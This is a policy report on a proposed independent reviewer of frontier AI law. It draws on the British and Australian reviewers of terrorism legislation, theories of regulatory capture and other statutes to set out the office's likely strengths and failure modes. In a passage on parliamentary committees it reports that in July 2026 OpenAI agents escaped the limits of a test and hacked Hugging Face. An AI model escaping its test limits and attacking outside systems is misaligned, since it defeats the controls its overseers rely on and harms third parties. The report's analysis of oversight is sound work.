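# An independent reviewer for frontier AI law: likely strengths and failure modes

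## What an independent reviewer of frontier AI law would be

An independent reviewer is an office-holder outside government who examines how a law works in practice and publishes the findings, but who cannot make rules, punish anyone or veto a decision. Lawyers call this work post-legislative scrutiny, which means checking whether a law already in force does what the legislature intended and what drawbacks it has. The United Kingdom and Australia each have an independent reviewer for their terrorism and national security laws. A reviewer of frontier AI law would do the same for the statutes that govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, known as developers, train and release these models, and the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

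The case for a special office rests on secrecy. Developers know how their models behaved in testing and what went wrong. Governments know some of this because developers tell them in confidence, and they know other things from their intelligence services. Legislators and the public know much less, so they can't easily tell whether the law works.

### Three parts and one limit

The standard definition comes from Anderson (2014), a former holder of the British post. *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* describes three elements of the office. The government chooses a reviewer for their independence from it. The reviewer has unrestricted access to classified documents and security staff. The reviewer's conclusions, welcome or not, go promptly to Parliament and the public as well as to ministers. Anderson considers each element unremarkable alone but the combination radical.

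The role seems to depend on three things: independence, access to intelligence, and publication of the reviewer's findings. Without independence, it would be an internal review, and governments already produce plenty of those. Without access, the reviewer would know no more than an academic working from public sources. Without publication, the reviewer would be a confidential adviser whose criticism ministers could quietly ignore. A reviewer with all three has seen the intelligence, so ministers cannot use their old excuse that critics would think differently if they had seen it.

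Developers have their own version of the excuse, that outsiders do not know what developers' internal tests show. A reviewer of frontier AI law would have to overcome both versions, and so would need more access than the terrorism law reviewer on which the office is modelled. Security clearance, the official permission given after vetting to see classified material, would give the reviewer access to government files but not to OpenAI's. A statute would have to give the reviewer a right of access to developers' documents and staff.

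A reviewer cannot compel a change of policy. Anderson acknowledges that reviewers may hope ministers will weigh their conclusions with particular care, but cannot presume that a government with the same knowledge, which must also consider budgets and voters, will follow their advice. Nor does Anderson think the office should have as much influence as Parliament or the courts, since a reviewer is one unelected person.

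The British Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation tells the public that the office cannot investigate particular incidents or provide redress for them. If an AI reviewer had the same limits, anyone harmed by an AI system would still need a court or a regulator.

### How it differs from other overseers

An independent reviewer would report on how a regulator used its powers to make and enforce rules, but would have none of those powers itself. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers in the UK Parliament, called for a regulator. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a body that would set codes of practice, impose transparency requirements and sanction wrongdoing. The campaign group ControlAI wants something similar, but by turning the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) into a regulator with authority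 to enforce safety standards on frontier models. A reviewer would not compete with a regulator. It would depend on one, or at least on some official with powers, because otherwise it would have little to review.

AISI, a government body, currently tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its staff might find, for example, that a new model can break into a company's network. An independent reviewer would examine whether the law obliged anybody to do anything about it.

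An auditor checks one company against a standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would have licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations to do this for AI developers. If a developer meets every requirement of a useless standard, an honest auditor will report that it complies. A reviewer would judge whether the standard itself is useful.

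Inspectors general, found mostly in the United States, work inside government departments and investigate waste and misconduct there. The US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, the federal centre for testing frontier AI, has one. Its inspector general might look into how CAISI spends its money or handles confidential files. Inspectors general mainly examine how officials behave, whereas a reviewer would examine whether the law achieves its purpose, and might find that it does not even though every official acted properly.

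A parliamentary committee comes closest, since it too publishes findings and cannot force ministers to accept them. It can also press people for immediate answers in a way that a lone reviewer cannot. On 13 October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. Its members then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

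Parliamentary committees lack the access to information that a reviewer would have. The formal powers listed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) allow its members to require documents and examine witnesses, but don't include a right to see classified material. A letter from another committee shows the difference. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about it. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks basic questions, including what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and how confident the government is that developers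 test their models properly before release. A reviewer would have found the answers in files they had a right to read, without needing to ask the minister.

### What the reviewer would examine

Whether a law works depends on what it is for, and people disagree about what frontier AI law is for. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disputes about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A reviewer could not settle those disputes, but one with access could find out a good deal about at least four narrower matters.

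One question for a reviewer is whether the law covers the right models. Legislators have tended to set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong, and both may be. Computation is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less of it. A fixed threshold may then miss dangerous models. It may also cover harmless ones as computation gets cheaper and ordinary models grow. A reviewer could compare confidential test results for models just above and just below the threshold, and report whether they differ enough to justify treating them differently.

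California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. It is hard to judge from outside whether these duties work. If officials receive no reports for a year, there may have been no incidents, or developers may have failed to report them. A reviewer could compare the reports with the developers' internal incident logs. The Hugging Face affair is a poor guide here because it became public anyway, and reporting duties are most useful for incidents that otherwise would not.

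The reviewer would also examine any powers to delay or stop a release. UK regulators have no such power today, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains, but a frontier AI law might well create one. Most of the evidence behind each decision would be secret, including the developer's test results and perhaps intelligence about likely misuse. A developer whose model officials had blocked would have a strong incentive to protest but might be unable to publish its reasons. Officials might also be too lenient with a favoured national company. This is the part of the job most like reviewing terrorism law, where ministers and police also use strong powers on evidence they cannot disclose. A good reviewer would read the files on releases that officials allowed as well as those they stopped, because developers would not complain about decisions in their favour.

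The last matter is cost. Compliance takes money and staff, and delays keep useful products off the market. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade, which it equates to as much as £38 billion in extra output a year. If those estimates are right, a rule that slows adoption even slightly is expensive. But the committee argues that people and businesses will not take up AI they do not trust, so good safety rules would speed adoption. Both effects could be real, and their relative size is an empirical question that developers and ministers each have reasons to misjudge in public.

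A reviewer would test claims like the one that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, made at the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026. Narayan said that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. Part of the argument was that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) contrasts this with the view of John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the copyright owners, which falls short of a ban.

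Any competent lawyer can say that much without clearance, but would need to see the companies' internal documents to know whether copyright law has led any developer to avoid training models in Britain.

An independent reviewer might report too slowly to keep up with AI. The British reviewer of terrorism law reports roughly once a year, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights concedes in its own report that no report can keep up with the accelerating change that AI brings. The problem may be less serious for a reviewer of the law, because laws change more slowly than models. But a finding that a threshold failed last year is of limited use if everyone already knows it has failed this year, so the office would probably need to publish short reports between the annual ones.

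### The law in December 2026

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. In a written answer of 28 September (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Lord Wood of Anfield said the government's position is that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. For example, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants has to obey data protection and equality law. This approach largely leaves out the developer that built the underlying model.

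Two committees criticised this position within ten weeks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September, after an inquiry that began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. It objected that the law holds the users of AI responsible but not its designers. It called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, bans on some uses and a single regulator. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, so its bill would cover more than frontier models.

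*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, is closer to the subject. It lists ten gaps. The UK has not defined acceptable harms or thresholds of risk. The government has no statutory power to access models, and nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are insufficient. Developers do not have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before a release, and no one has the power to restrict or halt deployment. Safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, most obviously when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because it can never recall them. The other two gaps are in liability and redress, and in protection for whistleblowers.

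The ten do not include the lack of anyone to check whether the resulting law works, which is understandable when the law does not exist. But the committee's remedy would give such a person plenty to do. Its members think that five approaches may be necessary together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They also want the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. With five overlapping regimes, probably under several departments, each body is likely to know its own part without anyone looking at the whole.

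The government has not rushed to legislate. Narayan (2026) told the committee in a letter of 23 September that the full range of interventions was still under consideration, and a few days later told the conference audience that there would be no bill "for the sake of doing a bill". The reply to the human rights committee came on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline, and stressed the role of existing regulators. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), there is no timetable for a dedicated bill. Burnham conceded that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, does not fully deal with the problem.

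Other jurisdictions have gone further. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission enforces those duties. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York followed in December 2025 with the broadly similar RAISE Act. The US federal government relies on promises. Six companies agreed in a September 2026 accord with President Trump to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

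A reviewer could start work now in the EU, California or New York, but a British one would have no frontier AI law to review. The realistic way to create the office in Britain is through a clause in a future bill that also creates the powers the reviewer would monitor.

### Evidence by analogy, and four tests

Nobody appears to have proposed such an office in detail, in the UK, Australia or anywhere else. The nearest official idea is one of the four principles that Prime Minister Andy Burnham put to MPs on 30 November, that independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham added that these experts might be based inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). His plan is for checking developers and does not cover who would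 review the law.

Police Oracle's *New laws are needed to combat AI chatbots, says independent reviewer* reports that Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation has called for new laws against chatbots that could radicalise their users. The same person now also reviews the law on state threats such as espionage and foreign interference, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, so there is a precedent for adding a new field to an old office. However, it is unclear whether a terrorism lawyer is the right person to judge a computation threshold.

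The evidence for and against the idea therefore comes from analogies, and few of them are close. In 2014 Anderson knew of only two governments that invited review on these terms. In terrorism law, the state holds most of the secrets and uses most of the powers, so a government that wants review to succeed can open its files. In frontier AI, private companies hold most of the secrets, and the majority of the most advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China. A reviewer in London might have a full legal right of access but struggle to use it with a company in San Francisco. Evidence about terrorism reviewers is probably a good guide to how ministers would treat criticism, but a rather poor guide to how companies would treat inspectors.

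Four tests bring out what the office would have to achieve.

The first is influence, meaning whether anyone with power, in government or at a developer, acts differently because of what the reviewer publishes. The reviewer cannot compel anything, so the office's success depends on this influence. A duty to respond, which would legally require the government to answer recommendations publicly and by a deadline, might help, though the government could still reject them.

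The second is resistance to capture, which is the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. Anderson mentions this risk in passing, noting that a reviewer has every reason to speak plainly unless they have "gone native". A reviewer of AI law could be captured by either the government or the industry. Few people understand frontier models and have never worked for, advised or hoped to join a developer. The September letter to the AI minister raised a case of this kind. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

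The third test is access to secrets, which covers both what the reviewer may see and how much of it can be published. Redaction, the removal of passages before publication to protect state or trade secrets, can leave a report with little useful content even if its author saw everything. At the November hearing, Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A reviewer would need some protection against similar redaction by companies and ministers.

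The fourth test is public trust. Most people will never read a reviewer's report, and those who do cannot check the secret parts, so they have to decide whether to believe the reviewer. A trusted reviewer can reassure people when a law is working and warn them when it is not. But the office might also raise confidence in a law that does not deserve it.

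## Arguments from theory: how access and publicity could give influence

A reviewer with no power to give orders has influence only if powerful people would lose something by ignoring the reviewer's findings. In *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, Anderson explains why they might, based on how ministers answer their critics.

### Why secrets make a reviewer hard to dismiss

If a campaigner says that a police search power is useless, the minister can give the familiar reply, "If you had seen what I have seen". Listeners cannot tell whether the files support this, because a minister defending a bad law with no evidence in the files could say the same thing.

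Now suppose the critic is a reviewer who has read the same files. The minister can still say that the reviewer has misjudged the evidence, or that a change would cost too much, but has to argue those points publicly. This is why Anderson thinks a reviewer's criticism could be "devastating". The reviewer's approval is valuable for the same reason. Sceptics have more reason to listen to praise for a law from someone who knows the secrets and owes the government nothing than from the government's own ministers. A government therefore has a motive to invite review despite the risk of damaging criticism, because it cannot produce that kind of approval itself.

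In 1984 Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, said that the British reviewer should be someone whose good name would give the findings weight, since part of the material behind them would stay secret. The argument depends on readers trusting the reviewer's reputation when they cannot see all the evidence.

The argument weakens if access, publication or independence is only partial. If the reviewer has seen only some of the files, the minister can still say that the reviewer would think differently after seeing the rest. Officials might also hand over only the files that make the law look good. Anderson answers that a reviewer who suspects this can tell Parliament or the press, and that both sides know it. That threat probably works on a Home Secretary, but it would be weaker against a developer in California whose executives do not answer to Parliament.

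If the reviewer publishes too late, Parliament may already have voted, and ministers no longer need to defend their position. Private advice can still have influence. Anderson mentions commenting on draft codes of practice and talking to ministers about clauses they were considering.

A reviewer with a personal stake in a review's conclusions has a reason to slant them, and the most obvious stake is keeping the job. Under the British rules that Anderson describes, the government alone decides whether to reappoint a reviewer at the end of a term, up to a limit of ten years. Anderson's first term lasted three years. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that incentive, but it would also keep a poor reviewer in the job for longer.

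The argument also assumes that MPs, judges or journalists will read the reviewer's reports. *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2013) studies offices that have influence but no authority inside US federal agencies. It warns that their effectiveness can't be taken for granted, because someone has to build their influence deliberately and maintain it. Anderson found that the government was most attentive when it knew the reviewer was about to discuss a sensitive issue in public. So putting a report on a website is probably not enough publicity.

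### How a reviewer could be won over

Theories of capture describe how an overseer acquires a stake in what it concludes, sometimes without noticing. In the classic economic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains its own regulation and benefits most from it. The state can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, especially keeping out new competitors. A favourable rule may be worth a fortune to a few firms while costing each voter very little, so the firms lobby for it and most voters never hear of it.

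Stigler's best example is state limits on the weight of trucks. In the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and the railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds if the truck served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Across the country, limits tended to be stricter where railway journeys were short and the railways had most to lose. But journey length, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted for only about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones.

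A reviewer has much less to offer developers than a regulator does, because it cannot grant licences or set weight limits. On Stigler's logic, developers would spend less on winning it over. They would still spend something, because a friendly report could help to keep a rule they like, even a strict one. An established developer might favour expensive safety duties that a start-up could not afford, much as the railways favoured weight limits, and would welcome a finding that the costs were reasonable.

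The ministry has more to offer, since it appoints and funds the reviewer. Stigler thought preaching to regulators was pointless and wanted to reward them "on a basis unrelated to their services" to the industry. For a reviewer of AI law, that suggests fixed pay and a ban on working for a developer afterwards.

Working part-time might leave an AI reviewer open to pressure from the industry, even if it protects them from the ministry. Anderson opposes making the post full-time, because a reviewer who continues to practise an independent profession can better resist pressure. This makes sense for a barrister. When the Home Office offered Anderson the job, Anderson was acting for an alleged former associate of Osama bin Laden whose assets had been frozen at Britain's insistence. But for an expert in machine learning, the obvious outside work would be with AI developers.

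Stigler's theory also provides an argument for the office. Voters ignore small harms because finding out about them takes more effort than it is worth, and Stigler expected politics to serve voters better if it took less. A readable public report by someone who has already read the files would reduce that effort.

Capture can also happen when nobody offers the overseer a reward. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, discusses Stigler's approach alongside models with three parties: a government, a regulator and a firm that knows more than either. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, build a three-party model in which the government wants to know whether the firm's costs are high or low. The regulator can do its own study at a cost of *m*, which is right with probability *μR*. The firm offers a free but less accurate study, which is right with probability *μF*, where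 ½ ≤ *μF* < *μR*.

The government can see that it has received a study but cannot judge its quality, so it pays the regulator *m* whether the regulator does its own study or passes on the firm's. Doing its own study costs the regulator *m* and leaves it with nothing, while passing on the firm's study lets it keep the whole *m*. The firm also gains, because it can get better terms when the government knows less about the firm's costs. Both are better off without any bribe or threat, and the government makes its decision with worse information.

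Agrell and Gautier give real cases. In 1974, the US workplace safety agency regulated vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics, relying on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In 2001, Sweden's electricity regulator endorsed rules on service quality that the industry's association had written. When Parliament pressed for independent rules, the regulator took the structure and amounts in its proposal from the industry's version.

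This model fits a reviewer of AI law well. Testing a frontier AI model independently takes engineers and computing power, and a reviewer with a small staff would have little of either. A developer could offer finished results, a clear summary and someone to explain them. Parliament would get its annual report either way and could not easily tell how much of the analysis came from the developer. A right to read the developer's files would only partly solve this, because the files hold results only from the tests the developer chose to run. The reviewer would depend on the ministry in a similar way, since officials know which government files exist and which matter.

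In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), an interest group has more power when it gains from regulation that leaves the legislature poorly informed about the industry. A second source of information would help narrow this gap in knowledge. If the developers agreed, AISI could check some of what they told the reviewer. The reviewer could also ask one developer's engineers about another developer's claims. Rivals have reason to point out each other's mistakes, but they may keep quiet about a weakness they share.

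Even a well-informed reviewer with no financial motive could come to share the industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or whom they know socially. In one of Kwak's stories, staff setting up a new US consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010. An employee of the bank's regulator was also there, and said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

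Kwak supports the idea with experiments. People give more money to members of their own group even when the experimenter has formed the groups at random, and Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others. These results show that group loyalty forms easily, although sharing out money in a laboratory is very different from reviewing a statute.

All of Kwak's mechanisms could affect a reviewer of AI law. Leading AI researchers have high status, and the field is small enough that a technically qualified reviewer would probably know some of them already. The reviewer might also come to identify with officials. Anderson worked about one day a week in a secure room at the Home Office. He valued the informal conversations there as a way to spread ideas, and he presumably picked up ideas from officials too.

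Anderson also met people whom the police had stopped, arrested or imprisoned under the laws he reviewed, which must have made it harder to see things only as officials did. An AI reviewer would have no such obvious group to meet, because people whom a weak AI law leaves exposed to a risk may not know it. The reviewer could meet campaigners instead, but they too can capture an overseer. Some critics say that environmental groups have captured the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a reviewer from the AI safety movement might be too quick to judge any law inadequate.

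### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the public thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a frontier AI law works. An honest reviewer makes some mistakes, approving a working law 90% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time. The probability that the law works and wins approval is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The probability that it is flawed but wins approval is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. So after an approval, the probability that the law works rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or about 0.91.

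Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the reviewer is captured, and that a captured reviewer approves everything. The reviewer would then approve a working law 95% of the time and a flawed one 60% of the time.

| | Honest reviewer | 50% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 0.69 | 0.845 |
| Probability that the law works, after approval | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Probability of criticism | 0.31 | 0.155 |
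| Probability that the law is flawed, after criticism | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Share of flawed laws that the reviewer criticises | 80% | 40% |

The risk of capture reduces the boost that approval gives to confidence in the law from 21 percentage points to 9. Criticism remains as persuasive, because in this example only an honest reviewer criticises, but it is half as frequent, and most flawed laws pass review. A minister who wants the reviewer's approval to be convincing therefore has a selfish reason to appoint someone willing to criticise.

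Repeated approval also raises suspicion. If the reviewer approves five separate laws in a row, each with the same odds as the first, the probability of capture rises from 50% to about 86%. An honest reviewer who happens to review five good laws would face the same suspicion.

Such a reviewer might be tempted to find fault to look independent. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that an honest adviser who fears seeming biased has an incentive to lie, and that if the fear is strong enough, the advice conveys no information. Suppose the honest reviewer in the example worries about appearances and criticises 40% of working laws instead of 10%. The probability that a criticised law is flawed then falls from 0.77 to 0.46. Ministers could reasonably dismiss such criticism, so a reviewer needs to be willing to say that a law works when it does.

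A mild bias towards the government may do less harm than one would expect. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that leaders can learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser's. For example, a reviewer who leans towards the government might approve 99% of working laws and 60% of flawed ones. When this reviewer criticises a law, the probability that the law is flawed is about 0.94, higher than for the honest reviewer. But the friendly reviewer still misses most of the flawed laws. I would choose the honest one, since the office exists to find out which laws do not work.

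### The reviewer as a veil

The strongest theoretical objection is that even a reviewer whom everyone trusts could weaken other scrutiny. MPs, judges and journalists have limited time, and a respected reviewer's report that finds no problems gives them a good reason to spend it on something else. Anderson admits that review "can also operate as a veil" that shields powers from other forms of scrutiny, and cites a 2011 ruling in which a court relied on the reviewer's reports when it refused to hear a challenge to a police power.

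The danger is greatest when people trust the reviewer more than they should. In the worked example, suppose everyone believes the reviewer is honest when there is a 50% chance that it has been captured. After an approval, they think there is a 9% chance that the law is flawed, but the true figure is 21%. They will probably stop looking for flaws too soon. Without a reviewer, they would still have put the chance at 30% and might have looked harder.

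Anderson replies that review also supports other forms of scrutiny. A reviewer who has read the secret files can tell a parliamentary committee which of the government's claims are well founded. A reviewer can also examine how a law works as a whole, whereas a court considers only the cases people bring and the facts the parties present. Anderson does not think any of these forms of scrutiny has decisive influence alone, and expects them to achieve most when they work together.

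I find this reply convincing for a good reviewer but less convincing for a captured one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights once called itself "wholly dependent" on Anderson for testing the government's claims about intelligence. That compliments Anderson, but a committee that depends wholly on one person will repeat that person's mistakes. It would be safer for the committee to question the reviewer closely, as it did Anderson, and also hear from people who disagree with the reviewer.

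It is unclear whether the objection is stronger or weaker for AI. Frontier AI law receives less scrutiny that a reviewer could displace, which weakens the objection. But fewer people are in a position to notice if the reviewer is wrong, which strengthens it. Lawyers for terrorism suspects challenge the law in court, whereas a developer has no reason to sue over a decision that was too lenient.

### What theory cannot settle

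These theories do not establish how likely capture is, which greatly affects how much a reviewer's approval should raise confidence in the law. If the chance in the worked example were 10% instead of 50%, approval would still raise confidence to 0.88, nearly as high as with an honest reviewer. Theory also cannot establish how much ministers mind criticism. Anderson argued that they should find it hard to brush off, but he held the post at the time. He suggested that it would be interesting to test the claims of influence against the previous 35 years.

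Capture is also hard to recognise. If a law is good, a captured reviewer and an honest one could publish the same report on it. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes to sceptical readers that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have too many causes and data on matters such as whose children go to school together are hard to find.

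## Evidence from statutes: what reviewers are allowed to see and publish

A reviewer's access to information depends partly on the law that creates the office, and legislatures have differed widely in how much access and protection they write into these laws.

The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation and Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor are the closest models for an AI reviewer, because each is one person who examines how laws work. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members and examines whether counter-terrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency checks whether federal departments' national security work is lawful, reasonable and necessary. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees surveillance by public bodies. Many surveillance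 warrants also need approval from the Commissioner or a fellow judge, which gives them a veto.

The British reviewer's main statutory basis is *Terrorism Act 2006, Section 36* (2006). The Monitor has a whole act, the *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010*, on the Federal Register of Legislation, Australia's official collection of statutes. The American board rests on a 2007 act that followed the 9/11 Commission, the Canadian agency on its own act of 2019, and the Commissioner on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. With later amendments, their main terms are these:

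| | UK reviewer | Australian Monitor | US board | Canadian agency | UK Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Home Secretary | Governor-General, after consultation with the opposition leader | President, with the Senate's consent | Cabinet, after consultation with party leaders | Prime Minister, on the recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and senior judges |
| Who can dismiss | No rule | Governor-General, on listed grounds | No rule | Cabinet, but members hold office "during good behaviour" | Both Houses of Parliament; Prime Minister alone in a few cases, such as bankruptcy |
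| Term | No rule; three years in practice | Up to three years, renewable once | Six years | Up to five years | Three years, renewable |
| Documents and people | No rule | Any person | Federal agencies; others by subpoena through the Attorney General | Federal departments, except cabinet secrets | Public bodies, telecoms and postal operators |
| Penalty for refusal | None | Up to six months in prison, a fine, or both | None for agencies; a court can enforce a subpoena | None in reviews | No specific offence |
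| Who controls redaction | No rule | Monitor | Board, within the limits of classification | Agency, after consulting departments | Prime Minister, after consulting the Commissioner |
| Deadline for publication | None | 15 sitting days or 30 days, whichever is earlier | None in days | 15 sitting days for the annual report | None in days |
| General duty to respond | None | None | None | None | None |

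### Penalties in Australia, trust in Britain

Section 36 requires the Home Secretary to appoint someone to review the terrorism acts, and that person must report on the main act at least once a year. The section does not give the reviewer a right to read documents or question officials.

The reviewer's access comes from a promise Lord Elton made to Parliament in 1984, not from statute. Describing the post, he said the reviewer would have access to all relevant papers, including sensitive security information and ministers' correspondence. Anderson calls Elton's remarks "the foundational text of modern independent review". Today's reviewer also has very high security clearance, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. But a Home Secretary could withdraw the access without any change in the law.

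Australia's act sets out its Monitor's powers. The Monitor can summon anyone to a hearing and make them answer questions on oath. Outside hearings, the Monitor can demand information or documents in writing. The recipient gets at least 14 days to comply, and refusal without a reasonable excuse can bring six months in prison, a fine of 30 penalty units (roughly A$10,000) or both. Complying does not break any secrecy law.

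Anderson reported in 2014 that British reviewers had in practice been able to get what they needed, and he thought that full statutory backing, as in Australia, was logical but "perhaps not pressing". That view is reasonable for the Home Office, which has dealt with reviewers for decades, but it is a poor reason to leave access powers out of an AI law, because no developer has made a promise like Lord Elton's and a new office would have no tradition to appeal to.

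An AI law could easily copy another feature of the Australian act. Under the *Counter-Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2023*, on the Federal Register of Legislation, the federal police commissioner must tell the Monitor within 72 hours whenever a minister declares a security zone, an area where the police have special powers. The Monitor therefore doesn't need to know what to ask for. An AI reviewer could receive the same kind of automatic notice whenever officials blocked a model's release or received an incident report. The Australian notice is a weak safeguard by itself, since the declaration stays valid even if the police forget to send it.

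A reviewer with access to files also needs people to read them. The British reviewer has no staff apart from a special adviser and some administrative help from the Home Office and the reviewer's own chambers. In Australia, the *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Amendment Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation) made a full-time Monitor possible. A parliamentary briefing, *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Amendment Bill 2021* (Parliament of Australia, 2021), lists a framework for hiring staff and contractors among the bill's purposes. Funding came two years later, when the then Attorney-General, Dreyfus, announced A$8.8 million over four years for the first full-time Monitor and an increase in staff to eight, in *Appointment of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor*. Eight people is still a small staff for an office that might have to check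 a developer's safety tests.

### Which laws the reviewer may examine

Anderson noticed in 2014 that the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, by then largely in force, was not subject to review. Parliament filled that gap the following year by adding three statutes, in whole or in part, to the reviewer's remit. When a remit lists statutes by name, a new statute can escape review until Parliament adds it.

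Australia had a similar list until 5 December 2025, when amendments replaced it with a general definition (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The Monitor may now review any federal law to the extent that it relates to counter-terrorism or national security. If Australia passed a frontier AI law aimed partly at cyberattacks or biological weapons, the Monitor could probably review that part without new legislation. The rest, such as duties to publish safety frameworks for consumers' benefit, might fall outside the definition.

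A general definition would also suit Britain, because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects AI rules to come from as many as five sources. A reviewer whose remit covered only one named act would miss rules from the other sources.

The Australian act bars the Monitor from reviewing the priorities of the agencies that carry out the law, or how they use their resources. Copying this limit would be a mistake. It would prevent an AI reviewer from reporting that a release had gone ahead because AISI had too few engineers to test the model properly, even though that might be the main reason the law was failing.

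### Canada's right of access and its delays

Canada's agency has the broadest right of the five to see government files. It is entitled to timely access to any information a federal department holds, except cabinet confidences. This right overrides any other act of Parliament and covers legal advice that the department could withhold from a court. Officials must also provide the documents and explanations that the agency considers necessary, so a department cannot decide what is relevant.

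In practice the agency has often had to wait. In its annual report for 2021, it complained of delays and of limited access at the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, where reviewers could not search the records themselves to check that they had received everything. The act entitles the agency to "timely" access but does not define the word, and a department that takes six months to answer a request in a review commits no offence. The agency can complain in a published report, as a British reviewer with no legal right of access would.

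The difference between Canada and Britain is smaller in practice than in their statutes. A right of access changes who has to justify themselves in a dispute, but it does not make anyone search for a file quickly. An AI law would do better to set a fixed number of days for producing files.

The same caution applies to Australia's prison penalty for defying the Monitor. If no official ever goes to prison, the threat may be deterring everyone, or Monitors may be unwilling to start a prosecution against people whose cooperation they will soon need. The wording of the act is compatible with both explanations. A statute is good evidence of what an office may demand and what it can do about a refusal, but almost no evidence of whether officials answer promptly or provide complete files.

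### How reviewers get the job and lose it

Britain used to fill the post very informally. Before Anderson took over in February 2011, three strangers told his clerks that the Home Office wanted legal advice and came to his chambers. They then explained who they were and said the Home Secretary wanted him to become the reviewer. Anderson had no connection with her, political or otherwise, and later called the method "intriguing, if indefensible".

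The government made the post a formal public appointment in 2013. A panel now runs an open competition and lists suitable candidates, and ministers choose from that list. The current term is three years, renewable for another three, within a ten-year limit on tenure.

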